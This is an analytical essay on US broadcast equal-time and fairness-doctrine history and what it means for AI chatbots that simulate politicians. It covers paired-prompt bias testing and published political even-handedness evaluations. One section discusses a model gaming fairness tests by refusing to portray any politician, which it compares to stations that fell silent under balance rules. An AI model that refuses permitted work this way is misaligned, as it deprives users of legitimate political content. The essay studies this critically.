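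Once the suspension ended, minor candidates could again claim time after a debate. In 1962 a Detroit radio station carried a debate between Michigan's governor, John Swainson, and his challenger, George Romney. The FCC ruled that the Socialist Labor candidate could claim equal time, although his party had won only 1,479 of almost 3.3 million votes at the previous election. It made the same ruling for the Prohibition Party after Nixon debated Governor Pat Brown of California. The FCC reasoned that a candidate's appearance was exempt only if it was incidental to a news event, and that the candidates' appearance in a debate was the event itself.

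The FCC reversed itself in *Petitions of the Aspen Institute Program on Communications and Society and CBS* (1975). It found that the word "incidental" came from a draft that Congress had changed before passing the law. Debates would now count as news events if an outside group arranged them and the station carried them live and in full. The group could invite only the leading candidates, and the station would not have to give the others equal time.

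Two commissioners dissented. Robert E. Lee said the ruling let stations cover the major candidates' debates and press conferences and ignore everyone else's. Benjamin Hooks pointed out that an uninvited candidate would miss the debate and have no right to airtime afterwards. Congresswoman Shirley Chisholm, who had opposed the change, took the case to a federal appeals court, which upheld the FCC in *The Honorable Shirley Chisholm et al* (1976), with one judge dissenting.

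The FCC had earlier asked Congress for a numerical test, which Congress never adopted. In general elections, candidates could have claimed free time only if their party had won 2% of the state's vote in the previous election or, if the party was new, had collected petition signatures equal to 1% of the votes cast. The agency argued that the existing rule did not help the Vegetarian candidate, because stations responded by giving no one free time. Its test would have covered George Wallace's third-party campaign of 1968 but not Daly.

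A developer can let users role-play with every candidate on the ballot, but it is harder to have the model play them all equally well. The model may have learned from thousands of a senator's statements but only one leaflet by a minor candidate, so it will have to invent more of what the minor candidate says. The developer could use a threshold like the FCC's 2% to decide whose portrayals it must test and correct. For candidates below the threshold, the model could warn users that the portrayal is based on little material. If the developer chooses the politicians itself, for example for a simulated debate on its home page, some candidates may again be excluded, so it should publish the threshold before choosing.

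### Officeholders and foreign leaders

The FCC took its definition of a candidate largely from state ballot law, so it did not have to decide which candidates were serious. Singer (1967), in *The FCC and Equal Time*, defended this approach for state races because each state had already decided how easily minor parties could get on its ballot. But when the FCC ruled in 1950 that Communists who qualified under state law could claim airtime, Congress passed a law to prevent them from doing so.

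Singer's main complaint was that the rule applies only after a candidate announces, so a governor who has obviously decided to seek re-election can appear on television for weeks before her rivals have any claim to airtime. Singer suggested a fixed starting date instead, such as eight weeks before a primary or three months before a general election.

Officeholders also make speeches as part of their job. When Eisenhower spoke on television about the Suez crisis while running for re-election in 1956, his opponents demanded equal time. The FCC would not say whether his speech counted as a use, so the networks gave them the time. The FCC then decided that the speech had not been a use but that the opponents' replies had, which entitled Eisenhower to still more time.

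By 1975 the FCC had stopped trying to separate official appearances from political ones. CBS wanted it to exempt press conferences that a president called in his official role, but not those he called as a candidate. The FCC refused because it would have had to judge the content and likely effect of each one. Instead, it exempted live coverage of any candidate's press conference that a station in good faith considered newsworthy.

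A developer faces Singer's problem if it restricts simulations of candidates before an election. If a challenger has announced and the governor has not, a model that refuses to play "candidates" would play the governor but not the challenger. The developer can avoid this by applying the restriction from a fixed date to everyone who holds the office or is seeking it.

The equal-time rule does not cover foreign leaders unless they run for an American office, but its method of comparing people who are competing for the same post is still useful. A model that plays a country's prime minister should therefore play the leader of the opposition on the same terms. Whether it treats the prime minister like an American senator matters much less. The FCC's reliance on ballot law is a poor guide for foreign politicians, because a government may have kept its main opponent off the ballot. A developer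 that counts only official candidates would then be adopting the government's choice of rivals, so it should include opponents whom the authorities have jailed, exiled or disqualified.

### Supporters and the Zapple rule

As the Supreme Court noted in *Red Lion*, the equal-time rule did not stop a station from favouring one candidate's supporters. The FCC closed most of this gap in 1970 with a policy set out in a letter to Nicholas Zapple and named after him. A station that sold time to one candidate's supporters during a campaign had to offer comparable time to the opponent's supporters, but it did not have to give them that time free. Fringe parties had no claim to comparable treatment.

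In its 1972 report, the FCC called the Zapple rule common sense and saw no need to write it into its regulations. It asked whether a station could fairly give one party half an hour during a campaign and refuse the other, and it dismissed such cases as "exaggerated, hypothetical situations that would never arise".

A complaint about two Milwaukee radio stations described a very similar case. According to Sue Wilson, whose group filed the complaint, in The Brad Blog's *FCC* (2014), the stations let supporters of Governor Scott Walker of Wisconsin use free airtime to ask for votes and recruit volunteers before the 2012 vote on whether to recall him. They gave none to supporters of his opponent, Tom Barrett. The FCC rejected the complaint in May 2014, reasoning that the Zapple rule had rested on the fairness doctrine and so, like the doctrine, had "no current legal effect". Storer, a broadcasting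 company, had recommended in the early 1970s that the FCC give the rule a firmer legal basis, in its regulations or in the equal-time statute.

A developer whose rule covers only politicians can leave the same gap. A model might refuse to speak as either of two candidates but agree to speak as one candidate's campaign manager and not the other's. The rule should also cover spokespeople, relatives and invented supporters.

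Dead politicians belong in this category only in some uses. A history class that questions a simulated Abraham Lincoln gives no living candidate an advantage. But if a user has a simulated Ronald Reagan endorse someone in this year's Senate race, the simulation is being used as a campaign supporter. A developer that allows this should also let users have a dead president endorse the opponent, and the text should make clear that either endorsement is invented.

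### How talk shows became news interviews

Under the exemption for news interviews, a programme has to meet three conditions, which members of Congress set out when they agreed the final text in 1959:

- it is regularly scheduled;
- the station or network controls its content, format and participants;
- those choices rest on genuine news judgement and not on a wish to help a candidate.

Their examples included *Meet the Press* and *Face the Nation*. A presidential press conference fails the first condition because the president decides when to hold one. Almost any weekly programme, even a cookery show, can meet the first two conditions. Whether a programme qualifies therefore depends mostly on the third, which concerns why the producer invited a guest.

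At first the FCC applied the exemption only to traditional news programmes. In 1984 it extended the exemption to *Donahue*, a daytime show on which Phil Donahue interviewed guests and took questions from the audience. According to a comment to the FCC from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which gives journalists free legal help, the agency reasoned that Congress had not meant to confine stations to the traditional question-and-answer format. It would accept a broadcaster's judgement of what was newsworthy unless that judgement was unreasonable or in bad faith. It then exempted interviews on *Jerry Springer* in 1994 and on Bill Maher's *Politically Incorrect* in 1999.

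During California's 2003 race for governor, Howard Stern wanted to interview Arnold Schwarzenegger on his radio show without having to offer time to the 134 other candidates. *All Things Not-So Equal* (Serros, 2003) reports that the FCC's media bureau exempted the show, though it regularly featured strippers. The bureau added that programmes with news interviews did not need to ask for a ruling. Meredith McGehee, who ran a group that campaigned for better election coverage, objected that the decision blurred the line between entertainment and news. An FCC official told Serros that it was unclear what type of show the rule still affected.

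Three years later Schwarzenegger appeared on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* while running for re-election as governor. His Democratic opponent, Phil Angelides, had asked to appear, but the show did not book him. Angelides demanded nearly 16 minutes of airtime from 11 California stations. According to TV Technology's *Media Bureau rejects candidate equal opportunity complaint*, his campaign argued that the programme was entertainment, that Leno had promoted Schwarzenegger's career, and that no news event had prompted the invitation.

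The FCC rejected the complaint. TVWeek's *FCC Rejects Angelides’ Bid for Airtime* (2006) shows that, on the third condition, the FCC cited the producers' own assertions about their decisions. This was a generous reading, given Leno's part in Schwarzenegger's 2003 victory party. Access Online's *FCC Complaint Against Tonight Show Schwarzenegger Dismissed* reports that Angelides's spokesman called the rejection a political decision by a "Bush-controlled FCC".

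Stuart Benjamin, a law professor at Duke, offered a less partisan explanation on Volokh and Bambauer's podcast, *Free Speech Unmuted*. He thinks the FCC of the 1980s disliked the equal-time rule for the same reasons it disliked the fairness doctrine. The FCC could not repeal the rule because it was a statute, so it widened the exemptions, and later administrations of both parties kept them wide. If Benjamin is right, developers can learn more from the broad "news interview" category about how much the FCC wanted to regulate than about what news is.

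Broadcast law gives the most freedom to programmes that resemble news, but a developer should do roughly the opposite and restrict simulations of such programmes the most. The model may write both the questions and the answers in a simulated interview, so the news format mainly makes invented words look reported. A comic monologue in which a senator gets lost in a supermarket needs few restrictions, but a simulated transcript of the senator on a named news programme needs a notice in the text that the words are invented.

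The developer also has to compare portrayals in the same format. A model that gives one party's leader a respectful interview and the other's a humiliating sketch treats them unequally, even though it plays both. If a user asks for each leader in the same format, the model should mock one as readily as the other. It can identify the format from the request far more reliably than the FCC could identify a producer's motives.

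### Entertainers and reporters who ran for office

Performers who run for office are on the air for reasons unrelated to politics. Ricchiuto's *The End of Time for Equal Time?* recounts that in 1976 the FCC applied the equal-time rule to Ronald Reagan's old films while he sought the Republican presidential nomination. Many stations stopped showing them. Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity* adds that stations also stopped showing Schwarzenegger's films in 2003, and that some stations dropped an episode of *Saturday Night Live* because its host, Al Sharpton, was running for president.

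The comedian Pat Paulsen challenged the rule. He was on the ballot for the 1972 Republican presidential primary in New Hampshire and was due to appear in an episode of Disney's *The Mouse Factory*. He argued that the episode had nothing to do with politics, that he did not control what he said in it, and that the rule forced him to give up his living to run.

Paulsen lost his case in the Ninth Circuit, *Paulsen v. Federal Communications Commission* (1974). The judges preferred a clear rule to one that made the FCC decide which appearances were political. They also saw how a station could exploit an exception for "non-political" appearances. It could invite its favourite candidate onto show after show and discourage talk of politics, and viewers would still come to like the candidate.

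The rule had more serious consequences for William Branch, a television reporter in Sacramento who decided in 1984 to run for the council of Loomis, a town of about 4,000 people. He was on the air for about three minutes a day, so his station calculated that over 60 days it would have to give his 11 opponents a total of 33 hours of airtime. It told him to take unpaid leave, with no guarantee that he could return, and he dropped out of the race.

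Branch argued that the newscast exemption covered him because he appeared only on newscasts. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 1987. Robert Bork wrote for the court that Congress meant to exempt candidates who are the subject of the news, not those who report it. When a reporter covers a fire, the news event is the fire, not the reporter. Judge Kenneth Starr accepted the result because the FCC's reading was permissible, but he thought it "less sensible" than Branch's. He wrote that an employee who reads the news is doing a job, not receiving a favour the station grants to a candidate.

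Developers will meet similar cases, such as an actor or news presenter who licenses a chatbot that speaks in their style and then runs for the local council. The reasoning in *Paulsen* applies well to the bot, since hours of friendly conversation about cooking could win votes even if the bot never mentions policy. The developer should therefore treat it as a candidate's bot from the day that person announces their candidacy. But this need not be nearly as burdensome as the rule was for Branch, whose station would have had to give up 33 hours of its schedule. A developer can offer 11 opponents bots of their own and leave the presenter's running.

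Celebrities' earlier work should be treated differently. A model can write a scene in the style of an actor's old films even if the actor is now a candidate, because the user is asking for a fictional character. The rules for candidates should apply once the character uses the actor's own name or talks about the campaign.

### Fixed categories or case-by-case judgement

The equal-time rule worked fastest when nobody disputed which candidates or programmes it covered. Donald Trump got free airtime the day after Kamala Harris's *Saturday Night Live* sketch, because the two were declared candidates for the same office and the sketch was plainly not a news interview. Even so, Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, said that the appearance had broken the rule. Benjamin told Volokh and Bambauer that Carr was wrong, because NBC had not refused a rival's request.

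Disputes over categories took much longer to resolve. The Ninth Circuit ruled on Paulsen's case two years after his primary, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on Branch's three years after his election, when neither man was still a candidate. The FCC answered Angelides before election day, but he was asking it to apply a reading of the exemption that it had already settled.

Fixed categories are quick to apply, and outsiders can check whether a developer has followed them. But they catch people like Branch, whom nobody was trying to favour, and they can require equal treatment for more candidates than is practical. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that more than 60 people declared for California's 2026 primary for governor. It argues that a talk show that owed time to all of them would interview none. People can also plan around fixed categories, as when an incumbent delays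 announcing their candidacy.

Case-by-case judgement can spare Branch and exclude Daly, but the results depend on who is judging. Ricchiuto argues that the FCC's string of exemptions produced anomalies and left the rule as little more than an administrative burden, and that Congress should either abandon it or radically overhaul it. In its January notice on talk shows, the FCC (2026) said that each exemption covers only the programme in question, as it existed when the request was made, so a station that had built its booking policy on twenty years of exemption rulings could no longer be sure that they protected it.

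Including too many people causes far fewer problems for a developer than it did for a station, which favours using fixed categories to decide whom a model may play. The developer can include everyone who holds or seeks an office, along with their supporters. Judgement is harder to avoid when deciding whether a sketch could pass for a news report, or whether a jailed dissident counts as a party leader's rival. In those cases the developer can follow the courts' practice of publishing each decision with its reasons. A campaign it turns down could then cite an earlier case and ask for the same decision.

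## Testing whether a model treats politicians alike

When Phil Angelides complained to the FCC that *The Tonight Show* had booked Arnold Schwarzenegger and not him, the agency relied on the producers' own account of their reasons. It could count each candidate's minutes on the air, but it had no way to find out whom the producers would have booked if the two men had swapped parties. A developer can run that kind of test on a chatbot, even though a chatbot's answers are even less visible than a booking meeting. The developer can send the model the same request many times, change only the senator's name, and compare the answers.

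### How a paired-prompt test works

To test whether its model plays Republican and Democratic senators equally well, a developer starts by pairing senators across parties. The two should have served for about as long and attracted about as much coverage, because a model will have more information about a famous senator than an obscure one, whatever their parties. The developer then writes requests that make sense for both, such as an opening statement on housing costs, a hostile television interview or a parody for a student revue. A speech to corn growers would be a poor choice if only one senator's state grows corn.

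Next, the developer sends each request twice, in separate conversations, changing only the politician's name. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions* (2026), which surveys earlier attempts to simulate politicians, warns that results change with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next. The developer should therefore use several wordings and repeat each one.

It should also repeat the whole test during a campaign. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a study that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily in 2024. The study found that the traits the models associated with particular candidates shifted over time.

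The developer then scores each answer on several points, because a model can favour a senator in more than one way.

| Score | What to record | A sign of unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Whether the model plays the part, declines, or writes a neutral summary instead | It declines one senator more often |
| Length | Number of words | One senator gets a full speech and the other a paragraph |
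| Quality | Structure, evidence and vividness | One speech would win a debate and the other would not |
| Caveats | Disclaimers and breaks in character | Only one senator's speech comes with a warning about accuracy |
| Tone | How competent, honest and likeable the speaker seems | One senator has dignity and the other is a fool |

A large test produces thousands of answers, so developers usually have another model score them, and that model may be biased. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had models from three companies judge whether 16 models followed published rules of conduct. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash graded fairly leniently and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 more harshly, and both slightly favored their own answers.

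A developer can check its grader against human raters and against another company's model. It can also take a finished speech, put the other senator's name on it and have the grader score it again. If the quality score changes, the grader is at fault.

### Anthropic's even-handedness scores

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The requests in each pair take opposing sides of a topic, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers and judges whether one is better or both are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. Two other scores measure how often the model refuses and how often it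 brings in opposing views.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison probably favoured Claude a little, because Anthropic gave its own models Claude.ai's standing instructions to be even-handed and gave GPT-5 and Gemini none.

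The headline score also doesn't show which side the failures favour. A model that scores 95% treats about 68 of the 1,350 pairs unevenly. It would get the same score whether those pairs were split equally between favouring the left and favouring the right or all favoured the left.

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models score a sample. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with the grader on 92% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. These percentages overstate the graders' reliability, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders who almost always answered "similar" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The grader's kappa was 0.76 with Opus 4.1 and only 0.55 with GPT-5.

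The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but only said the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. A test of simulated senators would need Claude's stricter standard, because a model could answer "as Senator Smith, I see many sides to this" without giving the senator's position.

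In April 2026 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. That setting is the closest to a persona bot on another firm's website. Much of the gain came from fairer handling of humorous stories with a political point, which is encouraging for satire.

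Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The lower rate also limits how much refusals can differ between the two sides. If half the requests come from each side and a model refuses 2.1% overall, the widest possible gap is 4.2% for one side and zero for the other.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the older Opus 4.8 was more likely to give one side a fuller treatment in persuasive pieces, or to attach disclaimers to only one side. On Claude.ai, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of its answers, compared with 59.5% for Opus 4.8. Acknowledging opposing views is welcome in an answer about tax policy, but a simulated senator who keeps conceding her opponent's best points is a poor likeness. A test of simulations should check that the model adds caveats equally often for each senator, without rewarding it for adding more.

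### The 600-prompt election test

Anthropic separately tests whether Claude follows its election rules. The test has 300 harmful requests, such as to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as to help with campaign content. Claude should decline the harmful requests and carry out the legitimate ones. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. In September, Mythos 5.1 carried out every legitimate request and declined 99.67% of the harmful ones.

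These results don't show whether Claude treats the two parties alike. A model could write a rousing speech for one party's candidate and a dull one for the other's, and both would count as appropriate responses in the test.

Anthropic added longer conversations in July 2026, in which a simulated user starts innocently and gradually pushes further. In one of the twelve scenarios, the user asks for code to help clone elected officials' voices. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of the 120 conversations. The test covers the misuse of simulations, but Anthropic does not report whether Claude protects one party's officials better than the other's.

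### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks what role the border plays, while the charged conservative version begins by saying that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

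- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that;
- refusing without a valid reason.

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. Among older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models show about 30% less bias. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

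OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask about something other than politics. OpenAI's October update to its page on the 2026 elections still cited this evaluation and gave no newer scores.

Neither company's published results compare a model speaking as one named politician with the same model speaking as another. Anthropic varies the viewpoint, and OpenAI varies the slant of the question. OpenAI's grading rules would even penalize a good simulation, because a simulated senator has to state political opinions in the first person.

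Anthropic's grading rules cover role-play, but they score it on originality, writing quality and how well it holds a reader's attention. A cruel caricature of a politician can score well on all three. To test simulations of politicians, Anthropic would need to add a score for whether the portrayal is accurate.

### What researchers have found about simulated politicians

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* comes closest to such a score. Its researchers told models to act as each of 710 named members of the European Parliament and vote on 47 proposals from 2024. The prompt included the member's party, country and other details, along with speeches from the debate. The researchers compared the answers with 27,770 real votes.

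The best model, a version of Llama 3, had a weighted F1 score of 0.793. F1 accounts for both wrong guesses and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1. Always guessing the most common vote, which was in favour, would have scored 0.666, so the model improved on that simple rule by only 0.127.

Its accuracy also varied by party, and was highest for centre-left, liberal and Green members and lowest for groups at both edges of the parliament. For the groups it predicted best, most of its mistakes concerned members who had voted against their own group. A member's national party was the strongest predictor of the simulated vote, which means the simulation reflected the party as much as the person. A senator of any party who is known for defying it could have reason to complain about that.

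Llama 3 is now an old model, and newer ones may have closed these gaps. But the pattern may arise because a model with little information about a politician defaults to its own political leanings. When the researchers gave the models no persona, the models' votes mostly matched those of centre-left, liberal or Green groups. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 42 models' own hypothetical votes with those of 1,327 members of Congress and found the models moderate on partisan issues and liberal on civil rights. Such leanings would distort simulations of little-known conservatives more than those of little-known liberals.

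Models can also exaggerate the people they imitate. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models imitate social media users who supported the Democrats or the Republicans. The models overused hashtags and emojis associated with each side, including the clown face, and reduced complicated political views to a few symbols. The users were not politicians, but a model imitating a senator with a catchphrase could easily overuse it in the same way.

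*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared how often models refused with and without a role-play persona. The personas were types of voter, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", who are religious and strongly conservative Americans. This is close to what a developer needs, but a developer has to know how often models refuse when playing named senators.

### A worked example of a refusal gap

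The following figures are invented. A developer sends its model 200 requests to speak as Party A's politicians and the same 200 requests for Party B's. The model refuses 8 of the first set (4%) and 20 of the second (10%), a gap of 6 percentage points.

Some of that gap could be luck, because a model that treats both parties identically will still refuse slightly different numbers in any one test. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the developer repeated the test with fresh requests:

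√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5 points.

The observed gap is about 2.4 times its standard error. If the model had no tendency to refuse one party more often, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about 2 tests out of 100, so the developer should take it seriously. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly two standard errors either side, runs from 1 to 11 points, so the true gap could be trivial or very large. To halve the standard error, the developer would need four times as many requests, or 800 per party.

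The calculation also assumes that each refusal is independent of the others, which may be false. Suppose the developer sent 20 requests for each of ten politicians per party, and 12 of Party B's 20 refusals concerned one senator who was in the news over a scandal. Without her, the model refused 8 of Party B's 180 remaining requests, or 4.4%, which is almost the same as Party A's rate. The developer would then have little evidence that the model treats her party differently, but it should still find out why the model refuses so many requests for her, since she is entitled to the same terms as anyone else.

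A developer that tests many things at once will also get false alarms. If it compares the parties on 20 scores and flags every difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, it should expect about one false alarm even from a perfectly fair model. It can guard against this by choosing its main scores in advance and retesting any surprising result with new requests.

### Equal refusals and unequal portraits

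Suppose the developer fixes the refusals, and the model agrees to play every politician. A user asks for a scene in which Senator A faces a heckler at a town hall. The model writes a senator who listens, quotes a letter from a local nurse and wins the heckler over. Another user asks for the same scene with Senator B, and the model writes a senator who loses his temper, gets the name of the town wrong and blames his staff.

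The model wrote both scenes without refusing or adding a disclaimer, and both are 300 words long and well written. But anyone who read 50 such pairs would see which senator the model portrays more favorably. A grader that scored only creativity might even prefer the scene with Senator B, because it is funnier.

Only the score for tone would reveal this. The developer can remove the names and ask readers to rate how competent, honest and likeable each speaker seems. It should use many scenes, because one town hall scene in which a politician comes across badly doesn't prove that the model treats politicians differently.

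### When the politicians really do differ

The main objection to paired-prompt tests is that politicians differ. One senator speaks in long, careful paragraphs and another in slogans and insults. One may repeat a false claim so often that any honest simulation needs more corrections. If a model plays both faithfully, its answers will differ in length, tone and caveats, and it will score as biased. A model that passes may have done so by giving every politician the same reasonable, lawyerly voice.

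Anthropic's viewpoint pairs suffer less from this problem, because one can usually write a decent essay for either side of a policy debate. But Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls the need for a clear and practical definition urgent.

One reply is to compare the portraits' accuracy instead of their content. The developer can ask each simulated senator how she would vote on a list of bills and check the answers against the record. The senators will vote differently, but the model should be right about each of them equally often. The test should use votes that took place after the model's training data ends, or the model may repeat results it was trained on. For the European Parliament experiment, the researchers chose Llama 3 partly because its training data predated the first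 vote. A developer testing Claude Fable 5.1, whose knowledge cutoff is June 2026, could use votes from July 2026 onwards if web search were switched off.

The direction of the errors matters too. A model could be right about each of two senators 80% of the time, but with errors that make one look more moderate than she is and the other more extreme.

Votes do not capture manner, so the developer cannot use them to tell whether a simulation mocks someone. The developer can instead compare each simulation with the politician's own words by having readers rate a mix of real and simulated transcripts without knowing which is which. The table shows invented ratings for dignity, on a scale from 1 to 5.

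| | Real transcripts | Simulations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator A | 4.1 | 4.5 | +0.4 |
| Senator B | 2.9 | 2.1 | −0.8 |

The simulations are 2.4 points apart, but half of that gap already exists in the real transcripts. The model added the other 1.2 points by making one senator come across better and the other worse. In practice, it might well make both come across better, since Herbold and colleagues found that people rated polished imitations above transcripts of live speech. If the model improved everyone by the same amount, it would be inaccurate but even-handed.

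Testers could also ask each politician's supporters whether the simulation sounds like her and makes her case as she would. Supporters know her arguments well and will notice if the model has given a weak version of them. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support.

Supporters will also enjoy flattery, so a model could satisfy both camps by portraying every senator as a hero. The developer can reduce this risk by asking opponents as well, and by including real transcripts to see how generously each group rates them. Partisans sometimes perceive bias in their own side's favor. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics.

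None of these methods works well for a first-time candidate who has no voting record, few transcripts and perhaps a dozen supporters. The developer can still test whether the party label alone affects the portrait by inventing a candidate, giving the model a page of biography and policies, and changing only the party between requests. Because an invented candidate has no real record, if the model portrays the Democrat as a thoughtful newcomer and the Republican as a crank, or the reverse, the difference comes from the model.

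## Whether duties of balance silence political speech

A model that refuses to play any politician would do well on most paired-prompt tests, because it refuses requests for both parties equally often and writes no speeches that could differ in quality or tone. Broadcasters could similarly satisfy the equal-time rule by keeping every candidate off the air. Critics of the two broadcast rules say that many stations did this, or at least avoided controversy, and that the public heard less about politics as a result.

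### Why silence is often the cheapest way to comply

Suppose a television station in the 1970s charges $1,000 for a minute of advertising, and a bottling company wants to buy a minute to oppose a ballot measure on recycling. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) describes a policy, dating from 1963, under which a station that had aired only one side of a controversial issue could not refuse to air the other side because its supporters were unable to pay. The station might therefore have to give the measure's supporters a minute it could have sold for $1,000, cancelling out what it earned from the bottler. A furniture shop would pay the same $1,000 without creating this duty, so even a station manager with no political views would prefer the shop's advertisement.

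The fairness doctrine was supposed to prevent this, because it also required stations to cover controversial issues. But the FCC presumed that stations were doing so, and by 1985 it had upheld only one complaint that a station had ignored an issue. Nearly all its orders enforced the duty to present contrasting views, which applied to any controversial issue a station aired, even one it had no obligation to cover. A station could therefore meet the first duty with a few programmes and limit its obligations under the second by airing no more.

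Complaints were expensive even for stations that won. In 1971 someone complained that KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, had given one-sided coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The FCC took more than 20 months to clear the station, which spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and 481 hours of its managers' and journalists' time. Spokane's three television stations together made about $494,000 in profit in 1972. NBC spent about $100,000 and four years defending an award-winning documentary on private pensions.

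The equal-time rule creates the same incentive, as the history of presidential debates suggests. Hazlett (2018), in *Making the Fairness Doctrine Great Again*, points out that Kennedy and Nixon debated in 1960, when Congress had suspended the rule, and that there were no presidential debates in 1964, 1968 or 1972, when the rule was in force. Debates returned in 1976, after the FCC had exempted them. The pattern fits the theory well, although Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Nixon in 1972 also had little to gain from debating, since both were incumbents with large leads.

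### What broadcasters told the FCC

In 1974 the FCC said it had seen "no credible evidence" that the fairness doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues. In 1985, after hearing from more than 100 parties, it concluded that the doctrine did reduce such coverage.

Some stations described programmes they had dropped or cut. A radio station in southern California cancelled a series on religious cults because of the likely cost of defending it, and one in Pennsylvania dropped a series on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith for similar reasons. A Houston television station interviewed a former city official about police pay, then cut the remarks about firefighters' pay to avoid raising a second issue.

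Others described standing policies. One owner regularly printed editorials in his two newspapers but was reluctant to repeat them on his radio station. CBS said its own stations limited how much time they sold for advertisements on ballot measures. Dan Rather, the CBS anchorman, recalled that reporters at a Houston radio station worried about the FCC, while reporters at the newspaper that owned it did not.

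Supporters of the doctrine, including the American Civil Liberties Union, called these statements self-serving, since broadcasters wanted the rule repealed. The FCC replied that a chilling effect is a state of mind, so the people who experience it are the best witnesses. It also argued that a broadcaster who admits to timidity damages its own reputation and risks trouble with its regulator. This second argument is weak, because the regulator was openly considering repeal and such admissions supported the case for it.

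More persuasive evidence came from groups that wanted to keep the doctrine. The Public Media Center helped campaigners use it to obtain airtime. When the bottling industry began advertising against a recycling measure in California, the measure's supporters wrote to all 500 stations in the state. They demanded two free advertisements for every one the industry bought, and urged stations to avoid the problem by refusing to sell the industry any time. Fewer than a third of the stations sold the industry time. In Miami, ten stations turned down tobacco-industry advertising after a similar letter. The National Rifle Association, which also supported the doctrine, complained that stations rejected its advertisements on ballot measures for fear of having to give opponents free time.

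These groups liked the rule, so they had no reason to invent a defect in it, although the Public Media Center may have wanted to advertise its own effectiveness. The California case also includes a count, but nobody knows how many of the 500 stations would have sold the time without the letter.

The figures on editorials also don't show how far the rules caused stations to stay silent. In a 1982 survey by the National Association of Broadcasters, only 45% of responding stations had aired an editorial in the previous two years. In comments filed before *Red Lion*, Bedford Broadcasting Corporation and other stations reported that about 40% of AM stations, 55% of television stations and 70% of FM stations did not editorialise in 1965. They blamed uncertainty about the FCC's rules, but admitted they did not know all the causes. A small music station, for example, may have had no opinion to offer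 and no one to write editorials.

In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a station near Philadelphia, partly for violating the fairness doctrine. WXUR had devoted much of its schedule to controversial issues and let people with opposing views take part, though in what the FCC called an antagonistic setting. An appeals court upheld the decision on other grounds, and the station went off the air. A station that played only music would have run much less risk. By 1985 the FCC was citing the WXUR decision as an example of how the doctrine stifled debate.

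### From the Syracuse case to repeal

The FCC kept the doctrine in 1985 because it was unsure whether Congress had made it law and knew that Congress was considering the matter. A case from Syracuse, New York, forced a decision. In 1982 the television station WTVH ran advertisements that called the Nine Mile II nuclear plant a "sound investment for New York". The Syracuse Peace Council complained that viewers had not heard the other side, and in 1984 the FCC agreed. The station's owner, Meredith Corporation, replied that the doctrine was unconstitutional.

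In early 1987 a federal appeals court told the FCC it had to answer this objection unless the agency decided that enforcing the doctrine was bad policy. Congress tried to settle the question first by passing a bill to write the doctrine into law. At hearings on the bill, Senator Ernest Hollings said a broadcast rule should achieve its purpose and burden stations as little as possible, but the two sides disagreed about whether the doctrine did so. President Reagan vetoed the bill in June, and in August the FCC ruled for Meredith and abandoned the doctrine.

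The FCC said that the doctrine's "net effect" was to reduce coverage of controversial issues. It had a legal reason to put this so strongly, because the Supreme Court had called the danger "at best speculative" in *Red Lion* but said again in 1984 that it would reconsider that decision if the FCC showed a net reduction.

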